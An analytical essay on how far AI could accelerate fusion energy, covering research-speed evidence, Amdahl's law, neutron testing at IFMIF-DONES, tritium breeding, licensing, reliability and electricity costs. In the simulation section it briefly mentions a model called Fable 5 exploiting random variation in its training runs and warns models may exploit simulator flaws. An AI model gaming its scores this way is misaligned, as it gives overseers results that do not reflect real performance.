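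According to the same safety report, as covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom the newspaper describes as Google DeepMind's chief, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

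These two statements can both be true. Companies can release models more often without the models' abilities improving any faster. AI might also have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The October report looked for an acceleration and found none, so it deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview, but it covers the period before the latest models came out.

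A much broader and longer-term study, published in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues in January 2026, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

This doesn't mean that AI makes science three times faster, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to use AI and would probably publish more anyway. Most of the papers also appeared before general-purpose models could do much research, so the figures largely reflect specialised models. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, and they suggest that AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data. If fusion researchers followed the same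 pattern, they would work more on plasma control, which has data from thousands of recorded shots, and less on wall materials.

### Why a faster task may not mean a faster project

Suppose a project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments, and 30 to decide what to do and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, and research acceleration is about 1.6. If people then need ten extra days to check the AI's code, the acceleration falls to about 1.35. Making the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten would save less than four more days.

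In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the same argument about AI research as a whole. They think even a hundredfold speed-up in some parts would barely help if many hard bottlenecks remained in the others. They also admit that nobody yet knows how many bottlenecks there are. Epoch AI has started to find out by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one.

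Some tasks affect the length of a project by more than the time they take. An AI that picks better experiments can shorten the waiting as well as the thinking, because the project needs fewer experiments. In the example, halving the number of experiments would save 15 days of waiting, almost half as much time as the tenfold speed-up in coding saves. If Jaffe and Sherburn's result carries over to physics, it could therefore be more important for fusion than the growth in coding activity.

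AI might also change which projects researchers take on. A mathematician using AI can attempt a proof that would have been too laborious before, and comparing completion times doesn't capture that. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* presents recent results by teams of AI agents working with human experts on open problems in mathematics, chemistry and software. These cases show that AI can widen the range of problems experts attempt, but they are selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate an average speed-up.

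A century of progress in a decade would require whole projects to move ten times faster, and outside mathematics, none of this evidence comes close to that. The better measurements of useful output suggest anything from no clear change to an increase of a few tens of per cent. But the models are improving so quickly that a measurement from the summer of 2026 may already be too low, and their current weaknesses in judgement and honesty may not be permanent.

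### Which of these settings fusion resembles

Fusion research resembles different fields at different stages.

| Stage | How researchers check a result | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma theory | Proof or direct calculation | Mathematics |
| Simulation and design | Score from a simulator | Software, TasteVal |
| Planning and interpreting experiments | Shots on a machine, then expert judgement | *Into the Unknown*, Kirgis and colleagues |
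| Wall materials and components | Laboratory tests, then years of use | A-Lab, protein design |
| Building and running a plant | Operation over many years | None of these |

Plasma theory is the part of fusion research most like mathematics, and the refutation of Grad's conjecture followed the same pattern of fast work and easy, reliable checking. Simulation and design should also speed up considerably, though a model may exploit flaws in the simulator, as Fable 5 exploited random variation in its training runs.

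Better choices could save the most time in experiments, because time on machines such as DIII-D is scarce. If AI let physicists learn as much from half as many shots, it would be like having a second tokamak. But Jaffe and Sherburn's models worked on problems that could be scored quickly and clearly, while a tokamak shot produces noisy data that several theories might explain. The agents in the two tests of whole projects were weakest at this kind of work, deciding what the evidence showed and when to abandon an idea. For now, the most likely gain is from physicists using AI to analyse each shot faster and plan the next one better.

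A laboratory can make a candidate alloy and measure its strength within days or weeks, and AI could help at this stage by generating better candidates, as it did with proteins. Testing whether the alloy survives years of neutrons from a fusion plasma takes much longer, and no existing machine can fully reproduce those conditions. Even if a model could generate a thousand promising alloys in an afternoon, engineers would still have to wait to learn which of them last.

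## Which steps cannot be done by thinking alone?

Testing wall materials is one of several slow physical steps between a good design and a working plant. A plant also has to make its own tritium and survive the heat that leaves the plasma. Its owners have to get a licence, build the plant and run it for years before anyone can call it reliable. AI could shorten many of these steps, but by very different amounts.

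### Neutron damage

A fusion neutron that enters the steel around the plasma can knock an atom out of its place in the crystal, and that atom strikes others in a cascade. Most of the atoms settle back, but some leave gaps or gather in clusters. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has left its place. Neutrons also cause nuclear reactions that leave hydrogen and helium inside the metal. Over time the metal swells, slowly deforms and becomes brittle and radioactive, as ITER's *Breaking ground at IFMIF-DONES* explains.

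In *DONES performance, experimental capabilities and perspectives*, Ibarra, Królas and colleagues (2025) plan to test steel to about 20 dpa for the first phase of a European demonstration plant and to 50 dpa for the second. They estimate that the steel would gain 11 to 14 helium atoms per million atoms for each dpa, or roughly 550 to 700 per million at 50 dpa.

Existing machines can't reproduce this combination of displacement and helium. Fission reactors produce neutrons with a different range of energies from fusion, and so do spallation sources, which knock neutrons out of a heavy metal with a particle beam. Beams of heavy ions damage only a thin surface layer, and they displace atoms orders of magnitude faster than a fusion plant would. Protons can produce the right ratio of helium to displacements, but they don't penetrate far enough for many engineering tests.

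IFMIF-DONES, under construction near Granada in Spain, should fill the gap. An accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at a curtain of liquid lithium 25 millimetres thick, flowing at 15 metres a second. The collisions will send neutrons, many with energies close to those of fusion neutrons, into samples just behind the lithium. DONES should take about two and a half years to bring 300 cubic centimetres of steel to 20 displacements per atom (dpa).

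Under the 2025 plan, DONES will reach full power in 2034. Ibarra and colleagues propose a first series of experiments, each followed by about two years of dismantling and examination. The dates below assume that DONES keeps to the plan and that each irradiation starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Experiment | Irradiation | Earliest results |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used in ITER | 1–3 months | 2036 |
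| Main properties of structural steel, 20 dpa | 2 years | 2038 |
| More detailed steel tests, or a blanket test | 2 years | 2040 |
| Advanced steels and heat-conducting alloys | 2 years | 2042 |
| Structural steel, 50 dpa | 4 years | 2046 |

The plan may already be running late. Construction of the main building was due to start in 2025, but the local council did not grant the permit until 16 June 2026, according to IFMIF-DONES (2026). Nova Ciencia's *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar* (2026) reports that work began that August. In July the IFMIF-DONES consortium said the programme was on schedule, so it may expect to make up the time.

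Any new steel invented by AI would have to compete for space in a very small test volume, and researchers must choose the contents of each experiment a few years in advance. AI could help more with deciding which steels to test. Ibarra and colleagues see ion and proton beams as a useful first screen, and a model could learn from thousands of those cheaper tests. AI could also help researchers learn more from the uneven doses within the test volume. Two years at full power would expose 500 cubic centimetres to at least 20 dpa and about 100 cubic centimetres to 50 dpa, so researchers could get early but statistically weak data on heavy damage around 2038.

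The history of DONES also shows that better ideas don't always shorten a delay. Physicists proposed this type of neutron source in the early 1980s, and an international team produced a conceptual design in the 1990s. Construction formally began in 2023. Engineers spent some of the intervening time on prototypes, but for much of it they had a workable concept and no commitment to build it.

Ibarra and colleagues, who work on DONES, place it "on the critical path" for fusion energy. That is probably right for a plant whose owners need to know in advance how long its walls will last. A company could instead build its first plant with an inner wall that it expects to replace often, and learn from the parts it removes. The ARC design that MIT researchers published in 2015 had a replaceable inner vessel partly for this reason. The company would not have to wait for DONES, but it would have more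 shutdowns and more radioactive scrap.

### Tritium

The amount of tritium a plant burns follows from the energy of each reaction. One gigawatt of fusion power running for a year releases 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules. Each reaction releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the plant needs 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions. Each of them uses one tritium nucleus with a mass of 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms:

1.12 × 10²⁸ × 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kg ≈ 56 kg

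Estimates of the world's civilian tritium stock are usually around 25 to 30 kilograms, most of it a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors in Canada. About 5.5% of it decays each year. With a 40% efficient turbine, a plant that sold 400 megawatts of electricity, as ARC is expected to, would need at least a gigawatt of heat. It could burn the whole stock in about six months.

Plants will therefore have to breed tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction supplies only one neutron, and some neutrons escape through openings or are absorbed by the steel. To make up for these losses, designers add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when one hits them.

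The breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei the blanket makes for each one the plasma burns. It has to exceed 1 because some tritium decays and new plants need tritium to start up. Suppose a one-gigawatt plant runs all year with 5 kilograms of tritium in its pipes and stores, and a new plant needs another 5 kilograms to start.

| Breeding ratio | Yearly surplus after decay | Time to supply one new plant |
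|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −1.4 kg | Never; it needs outside tritium |
| 1.02 | 0.8 kg | 6 years |
| 1.05 | 2.5 kg | 2 years |
| 1.10 | 5.3 kg | 11 months |

A difference of a few percentage points determines whether the number of plants could double every year or every six years, however fast companies could build them. Some researchers have proposed starting plants on deuterium alone, which produces a little tritium, and building up a stock that way. That would ease the limit, but each plant would use a lot of electricity before it sold any.

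A computer can calculate fairly well where neutrons go, so AI should help designers find blankets with a high breeding ratio. Getting the tritium out is harder to simulate. Liquid metals corrode their pipes, and a strong magnetic field slows their flow. The ceramic pebbles in solid blankets may crack or fuse under radiation. Tritium also seeps through hot metal, and operators have to recover nearly all of it. So far, researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions, according to TechSpot.

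The UK Atomic Energy Authority's LIBRTI programme will test breeding materials with a purpose-built neutron source. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the builder of SPARC, joined in July 2026 as its first international partner (*CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026). DONES will have room for small pieces of a blanket, and ITER will hold several test modules, though it won't burn tritium until 2039 and will expose the modules to a fairly low dose. Researchers can run many small blanket experiments at once, which suits AI better than waiting years for a steel to reach 50 dpa. But none of these facilities can test a full-size blanket around a plasma that burns for months, so the first power plants will have to do that.

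### Heat, magnets and construction

Neutrons carry most of the energy through the inner wall, but the rest leaves the plasma at its edge. In a one-gigawatt plant with a gain of 20, the helium nuclei supply 200 megawatts of heat and outside equipment supplies 50. If 100 of those 250 megawatts followed the magnetic field onto two square metres of wall, each square metre would receive 50 megawatts, close to the 63 at the Sun's surface. ITER's designers allow about 10 megawatts per square metre for continuous operation.

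Operators can reduce the load by adding a gas that makes the edge of the plasma glow, which spreads the heat over the whole wall. Physicists can already test this on several tokamaks in shots lasting a few seconds, so AI could help a good deal by controlling the gas and choosing what to test. But such short tests can't show how much metal would erode in a year, or how the wall would perform once neutrons had damaged it.

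Magnets are mainly a manufacturing problem. SPARC and ARC depend on a thin superconducting tape, and a full-size test coil that MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran in 2021 used about 270 kilometres of it. SPARC has 18 main coils, which would need almost 5,000 kilometres at that rate. In September 2026 the company placed what it calls its largest single order, for ARC tape from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). AI might help the factory waste less tape, but somebody still has to build the production lines.

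Large one-off machines also go wrong during assembly. Barabaschi (2025), who directs ITER, lists repairs to the joints of its vacuum vessel and to the cooling pipes of its thermal shield. Physics World reports that France's nuclear regulator halted assembly for a time in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Better inspection, with or without AI, might have caught some of these faults sooner, but repairing them still meant cutting and welding very large pieces of metal.

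The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) proposes a magnetic pilot plant and a laser facility to test technology for the first power plants. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) reports that the Commission wants both running by the early 2030s, with interested member states paying for them. Neither has a site yet. The plan for DONES allowed 11 years for construction even though it already had a detailed design, so the two new facilities seem unlikely to be running by the early 2030s unless they can be built much faster.

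### Licensing

Regulators have to decide how much proof of safety to require. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which are less strict than its rules for fission reactors. Britain exempted fusion plants from nuclear site licences in the same year. The European Commission intends to propose its own framework by 2030, according to Xinhua.

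AI could write and check much of the paperwork, and lighter rules would reduce it. But a regulator may still ask for measurements that don't exist. The EU wants the conditions for companies to build the first plants to be in place by 2034, about four years before the earliest DONES results on steel at 20 dpa. Regulators could license those plants on cautious assumptions, for example requiring operators to replace the inner wall early and inspect it often. That would save years, but the plants would spend more time shut down.

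### Years of operation

Long repairs inside the plasma chamber would reduce a plant's availability, which is the share of the time it can run. If a plant ran for a year between failures and each repair took six months, it would run for 12 months out of every 18, an availability of 67%. If it ran for five years between failures, its availability would be 91%.

Showing that failures really are that rare takes a long time. If they strike at random and M is the average time between them, the chance of seeing none during a time T is

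e^(−T/M)

If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none over a period three times the average gap between them is about 5%. So to be 95% confident that failures are at least five years apart on average, operators would need to run for 15 years without one.

Five identical plants could collect those 15 years in three. This is the best case for building in parallel, and an AI that watched all five would probably learn faster than separate teams of engineers. But the formula holds only if old parts fail no more often than new ones. Five plants that have each run for three years can't show what neutron damage does in the tenth year. So Cowley's allowance of about ten years for testing a pilot plant is partly a guess about how many problems come from wear.

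### How slow steps limit the total

Suppose a programme takes one unit of time, and AI can speed up a fraction f of it by a factor s. That part now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computer programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), so an infinitely fast thinker who could help with 30% of a programme would make it only about 1.4 times faster.

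The table applies the law to an invented fusion programme of 20 years, of which analysis and design take six.

| Case | Analysis and design | Physical steps | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 years | 14 years | 20 years | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.6 | 14 | 14.6 | 1.4 |
| Design takes no time | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Design ten times faster, physical steps halved | 0.6 | 7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

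Halving the time taken by the physical steps would save seven years, whereas going from a tenfold to an unlimited speed-up in design would save seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology in general advancing ten times faster. For the whole programme to match that pace, the physical steps would have to shrink from 14 years to about 1.4.

The law treats the physical work as fixed, but better thinking might reduce it. Suppose the 14 years are spent building a test machine and then a power plant, at seven years each. If AI made simulations good enough to skip the test machine, the programme would take 7.6 years.

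Skipping the test machine would be risky but might be worthwhile. If the plant had an even chance of working, and engineers learned as much from a failed plant as they would have from the test machine, the programme would take either 7.6 or 14.6 years, an average of 11.1. The main cost of failure would be money, since the developers would have to pay for two full-size plants. Investors who expected AI to bring rapid growth might accept that cost more readily than today's governments do.

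### Whether intelligence can get around the limits

Amodei examined such limits more generally in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of his argument, lists five things that would still hold such a model back. Experiments take time, some data don't exist, some systems are inherently complex, people can obstruct or insist on being involved, and physical laws set hard limits. Fusion has examples of all five: steel tests, missing neutron data, turbulence, licensing, and the single neutron that each reaction supplies.

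In a footnote, Amodei adds that even much smarter AI would eventually be limited by "non-intelligence factors". In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one reader doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no workaround. The objection is fair, and Amodei partly accepts it, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many limits given time. For fusion, it helps to ask what each workaround would require.

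Choosing better experiments requires the least. Researchers could send 20 steels to DONES instead of 200. Jaffe and Sherburn's result suggests that models are already good at this when the score is clear. Better choices wouldn't shorten any single irradiation, but they could make the first one test the right steel, avoiding a delay of about four years.

Replacing tests with simulation could save more time, but physicists need measurements to check a simulation against. They have plenty of measurements for plasma control but almost none for steel under intense fusion neutrons, which is why one of the official aims of DONES is to provide data for testing computer models. AI may therefore help much more with materials after 2038 than before. If a model had correctly predicted damage at 20 dpa, a regulator might accept its forecast for 50 dpa, which could save much of the eight-year wait between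 the two sets of results.

Developers can also pursue many designs at once. TechSpot reports that the number of private fusion companies has doubled in five years to more than 50. If ten independent designs each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But many of the designs share unknowns, so the true chance is lower. For example, if no available steel lasts long enough, most of the deuterium–tritium designs will have the same problem. Cheap AI design work makes this strategy more attractive, but developers still need the money to build all ten machines.

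### Robots that build factories

Those workarounds all assume that physical work continues at its normal pace. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar challenge that assumption in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, which could double in number about once a year.

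Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Today, extra factories are little use without workers to run them. If an economy could manufacture its workers, it could put most of its output into further growth. Binder calculates that such an economy would double its output in about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

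If this is right, construction would stop being a major obstacle to fusion. Robots could build tape factories, pilot plants and several neutron sources at the same time. But Binder's calculation covers copying things that industry already knows how to make, and deliberately assumes no new technology. Nobody has made a fusion power plant, so the tables can't show how long it would take to prove that one works. Ten copies of DONES could test ten times as many samples, but each sample would still need years in the beam. A more intense beam would be faster. Beyond some point, though, it would raise the same doubt as ion beams do, because damage done too quickly may not resemble the damage in a fusion plant.

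Binder argues that output could still grow a lot even if a few tasks can't be automated. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument when the shortage is of people, such as welders or inspectors, but it doesn't work when the limit is elapsed time, because 20 times as many people can't make a two-year irradiation finish sooner.

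Robots are also scarce for now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years on average, and that output can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open. Supplies of precision gears limit humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Robots may therefore come too late to build the first fusion plants but in time to build later ones.

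Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delay for a more general reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations change how they work much more slowly than inventors improve a technology. When electric motors replaced steam engines, factories gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production methods around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

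Binder replies that human-level AI would be more like an influx of skilled workers than the spread of a new machine. He also thinks a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that countries that refused it would fall behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is more convincing for utilities than for fusion developers, who already use AI for control, design and theory. Utilities buy plants that should last for decades, and a cautious buyer will want to see a fusion plant run for several years first, however clever its designer was. A government or a technology company that badly needed electricity might take the risk earlier, as Microsoft and Google have begun to do with their contracts. Such buyers could bring the first few plants forward, but large-scale building would still depend on how those plants performed.

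### Which replies help with which step

| Step | Choosing better tests | Simulation | Building in parallel | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron damage | Much | Little until DONES has data | More samples, same wait | Could build more sources |
| Tritium breeding | Much | Good for neutrons, weaker for extraction | Much, for small tests | Some |
| Heat exhaust | Much | Some | Some; several tokamaks exist | Little |
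| Tape and construction | Little | Some, for planning | Much | Much |
| Licensing | Some | Some, once tested | Some, across countries | Little |
| Reliability | Some | Some | Much for random faults, little for wear | Much, for repairs |

Robots may matter most to fusion in repair work. Radiation keeps people out of the plasma chamber, so operators already plan to replace its parts by remote control. In the earlier example, a plant that ran for 12 months between failures and took six months to repair was running 67% of the time. If better robots cut each repair to one month, that would rise to 92%, slightly better than if failures became five times rarer. Engineers could practise most of the repair work on a full-size replica with no plasma in it.

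## Would fusion electricity be cheap?

The fuel for a fusion plant would cost almost nothing, but the plant itself would be expensive. Likewise, the owner of a hydroelectric dam gets the water free but still has to charge enough for electricity to cover the cost of building the dam.

### Levelised cost

Energy economists compare power plants by their levelised cost. This is the steady price per megawatt-hour that would just cover everything a plant costs over its life, including interest on the money that built it. (An American home uses a megawatt-hour in about five weeks.) Suppose a plant costs C dollars per kilowatt of capacity, lasts n years and runs for a fraction a of the time, and its owner pays interest at a rate r. The part of the levelised cost that repays the capital is

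C × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] ÷ (8.76 × a)

The first part is the yearly payment, calculated like a mortgage payment, and 8.76 is the number of megawatt-hours one kilowatt of capacity would produce in a year of nonstop operation. At 7% interest over 30 years, a plant costing $8,000 per kilowatt requires payments of about $645 per kilowatt each year. If the plant runs 85% of the time, each kilowatt produces 7.45 megawatt-hours a year, so capital alone costs about $87 per megawatt-hour.

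| Cost per kilowatt | Interest | Running time | Capital cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 7% | 85% | $87 |
| $8,000 | 7% | 50% | $147 |
| $8,000 | 3% | 85% | $55 |
| $3,000 | 7% | 85% | $32 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has built a fusion power plant, but they show why reliability matters so much to the price. Loan payments stay the same whether or not the plant is running, so the less electricity it produces, the more it has to charge for each unit.

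*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) is the best collection of published estimates. It uses cost data from 56 studies and 10,000 simulations for each type of plant. In those studies, the average estimated cost of building a magnetic fusion plant is about $12,600 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,100 for the tenth. At 7% interest, the levelised cost of electricity is about $207 per megawatt-hour from the first plant and $115 from the tenth. For the tenth plant of other types, it is about $110 for laser fusion and $144 for pulsed machines that crush a plasma, though the $144 figure is based on only two estimates of building cost. All amounts are in 2018 dollars, and prices have risen by roughly 30% since then.

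Fuel accounts for about 12 cents of the $207. Making it completely free would change nothing that a customer could notice.

Most of the 56 studies date from 1985 to 2015, before the stronger magnets that SPARC depends on, so they may overstate the cost of newer designs. But the estimates may also be too low, because many of the studies were written by people who hoped fusion would succeed, and Böhnlein and colleagues left out the costs of waste, dismantling and replacement parts. Estimates in industry reports are similar. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they are typically $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour for the first commercial plants, and $60 to $100 only after companies have built many more.

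Leaving out the cost of replacement parts could be a large omission. ARC's designers plan to replace its vacuum vessel every one to two years, according to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor* (2026). Neutrons wear out the parts around the plasma in proportion to the energy produced, so replacement costs rise with output, as fuel costs do. *The value of fusion energy to a decarbonized United States electric grid* (Schwartz, Ricks and colleagues, 2022) assumes that running costs of this kind would add $4 to $26 per megawatt-hour.

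Dennis Whyte of MIT and colleagues have proposed a measure called economic Q, which must exceed 1 for a plant to make a net economic gain (MIT News, *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?*). A plant could have a scientific gain of 20 and still not make a net economic gain.

### How fast the price would fall

The first plants of any new kind are expensive, so fusion's long-term price depends on how quickly companies learn to build them more cheaply. Economists measure this by the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. With an experience rate x, the nth plant costs (1 − x)^d times as much as the first, where d is the number of doublings needed to reach n (about 3.3 for ten plants).

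Over several decades, the cost of solar panels has fallen by a little over 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and lithium-ion batteries have done about as well. Fission has done much worse. Böhnlein and colleagues cite historical reductions of 2% to 15% per doubling, depending on the country and the design, and some programmes in which costs rose as more plants were built.

Yet the studies of magnetic fusion imply an average rate of 19.5% between the first plant and the tenth, and those of laser fusion imply 30%. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich surveyed experts and think 2% to 8% is more realistic. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* quotes Tang as finding "a large discrepancy" between that range and earlier assumptions. In the table, the first plant costs $12,600 per kilowatt.

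| Experience rate | 10th plant | 100th plant | 1,000th plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $11,800 | $11,000 | $10,300 |
| 8% | $9,600 | $7,200 | $5,500 |
| 20% | $6,000 | $2,900 | $1,400 |

At 20%, fusion would be cheap after a hundred plants. At 2%, it would never be.

The cost of large, complex plants is likely to fall slowly as more are built. A solar factory makes millions of identical panels, and its engineers can test a change within weeks. A fusion plant takes years to build and combines magnets, vacuum equipment, tritium handling and a conventional steam plant, each with its own suppliers. Builders also have to adapt it to the site and to local regulations. Engineers find one plant's faults only after the owner of the next has ordered the parts.

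Egemen Kolemen, a plasma physicist at Princeton, thinks the ETH group may be repeating a mistake made about solar power. Many analysts expected solar to stay expensive, he told MIT Technology Review, according to Live in the Future, but prices collapsed after China invested heavily. The comparison is only partly convincing. By 2000 solar panels already had a long record of getting about 20% cheaper with each doubling, and the pessimists underestimated how many doublings would follow. Fusion has no such record. Still, Kolemen is right that nobody can measure an experience rate for a technology nobody has built, and a small, mass-produced machine might well have a rate above 8%.

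### What a grid would pay

A levelised cost doesn't show whether anyone would buy the electricity, because a megawatt-hour on a windless January evening is worth far more than one on a sunny afternoon. Researchers therefore use computer models to calculate the cheapest mix of plants that would meet demand hour by hour or year by year.

*The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (Armstrong, Field and colleagues, 2024) modelled the world to 2100 under policies strict enough to limit warming to 1.5°C.

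| Cost of a US plant in 2050 | Cost in 2100 | Fusion's share of world electricity in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| $11,300 per kilowatt | $6,000 | 10% |
| $8,000 | $4,300 | 27% |
| $5,600 | $3,000 | 38% |
| $2,800 | $1,500 | 50% |

Even in the second row's scenario, fusion starts slowly, supplying 375 terawatt-hours in 2050, or about 1.5% of the electricity the world used in 2020.

Fusion at $8,000 per kilowatt could compete with solar farms, which the same study puts at $1,327 in 2021, but only once solar supplies a large share of electricity. A solar farm that runs a quarter of the time needs about $49 per megawatt-hour to cover its capital on the terms used above. But solar farms in a region all produce at the same hours, so each new one is worth less than the last. Armstrong and colleagues represent this by adding $32 per megawatt-hour to the cost of solar when it supplies 25% of electricity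 and $97 when it supplies 45%, which brings the total to about $81 and $146. The $8,000 fusion plant, with running costs from Böhnlein's data, comes to about $115. Solar is therefore much cheaper for the first quarter of the market, and fusion starts to compete when solar's share is somewhere between 25% and 45%.

Whether fusion could compete depends almost entirely on that added cost, which cheap batteries would reduce. *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021) argues that if renewables with storage remain the cheapest way to meet all demand, there is no clear reason to build fusion. The MIT model also limits fission, on the grounds that many countries don't want it. The oil company Eni, an investor in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, paid for the MIT study but had no responsibility for its findings.

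Fission matters because it would do the same job as fusion. Schwartz and colleagues modelled a zero-carbon electricity system in the eastern United States in the 2040s. For fusion to reach 100 gigawatts, about a tenth of peak demand, a plant had to cost less than roughly $3,000 to $7,000 per kilowatt. Half of the variation in that limit came from differences in the cost of fusion's competitors, above all fission. Fusion did not compete much with other sources until it had displaced fission. Its capacity was also very sensitive to plant cost. In the middle case, a fall of $500 per kilowatt raised it from 10 gigawatts to 100.

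Gas plants would also compete with fusion if they could capture their carbon. Armstrong's group found that in New England, fusion had to be $4,000 per kilowatt cheaper to be worth building when gas plants with 95% capture were available. Location also matters. In their model, fusion at $6,000 per kilowatt was worth building in the American Southeast, which has little wind, under every carbon limit tested, but in the windy centre of the country only under the strictest limits.

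Fusion could supply up to 30% of Europe's electricity by 2100 if plants cost less than $4,000 per kilowatt, according to MIT Climate's *Is Fusion Too Late?* (2026). Fusion would save nearly €2 trillion, mostly because Europe would need less storage, fewer wind and solar farms and fewer power lines. Delaying fusion from 2035 to 2050 would cut the savings by more than half.

A plant that mainly fills gaps in wind and solar output has an irregular income. In one of Armstrong's cases, a fusion plant costing $8,500 per kilowatt earned 57% of its revenue from energy sales in 1% of the hours. It earned less than it needed in 16 of the 20 weather years simulated. Lenders would demand higher interest for that risk, or governments would have to guarantee part of the income.

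Storing heat could help fusion compete. A plant can keep its plasma burning all day, put the heat into tanks of molten salt and run a larger turbine when electricity is scarce. Trosino, Parsons and colleagues (2026) found that this raised the most that fusion could cost and still be worth building in a low-carbon New England from $8,000 per kilowatt to as much as $19,000. They don't list fission among fusion's rivals, though it could use the same tanks. Being worth building at $19,000 per kilowatt also wouldn't make fusion cheap, because a grid planner would pay that much only where the alternatives were very expensive.

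### Wires, and "too cheap to meter"

Customers pay for delivery as well as generation. In the United States, transmission, distribution and related costs have recently made up around 40% of the average electricity price. For example, a household that pays $170 per megawatt-hour, including $70 for delivery, would still pay $70 if a fusion company gave its electricity away.

Free generation could raise the total spent on wires, because people would use more electricity. Whyte told MIT Climate that even a magic source of unlimited clean electricity would be unusable at present, because the grid couldn't carry that much more power. A data centre or desalination plant next to the fusion plant would avoid most of the cost of wires, so large industrial users could get much cheaper electricity than households.

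In 1954, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Critics of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as an example of the industry's false promises.

Defenders of the industry reply that Strauss was talking about fusion. NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* recounts that Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued this at a conference in 2003. The claim is plausible because American fusion research was still secret in 1954, so Strauss couldn't have discussed it openly. But he also used the phrase in remarks that were clearly about fission. This Day in Quotes' *Too cheap to meter* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found both sides "partially correct".

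A service is "too cheap to meter" when measuring each customer's use isn't worth the cost, so the supplier charges a flat fee, as many broadband companies do. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, a household might still pay a fixed monthly charge for its connection. That charge would probably depend on the size of the connection, because the network's cost depends on the highest demand it has to carry.

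### What AI could change

AI could lower every term in the levelised-cost formula, starting with the cost of the plant, which depends heavily on design. Armstrong and colleagues note that SPARC's stronger magnets should let it use less than a tenth of ITER's plasma volume for each megawatt of fusion power. AI could look for similar savings by designing parts that are easy to manufacture, or a stellarator whose coils tolerate small errors.

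However, reactor equipment accounts for only 30% to 65% of a fusion plant's cost in the MIT analysis. The rest covers buildings, turbines, engineering and other costs. Schwartz's group assumes that the turbines and related equipment cost $750 per kilowatt. Even if AI made the reactor free, buying and maintaining them would cost about $12 per megawatt-hour.

Faster construction would also save interest. By the formula Böhnlein's group uses, interest at 7% adds about 29% to the cost of a plant that takes eight years to build, and about 7% to one that takes two. If robots could build a plant in two years instead of eight, its capital cost would fall by a sixth, even if robot labor cost as much as human labor.

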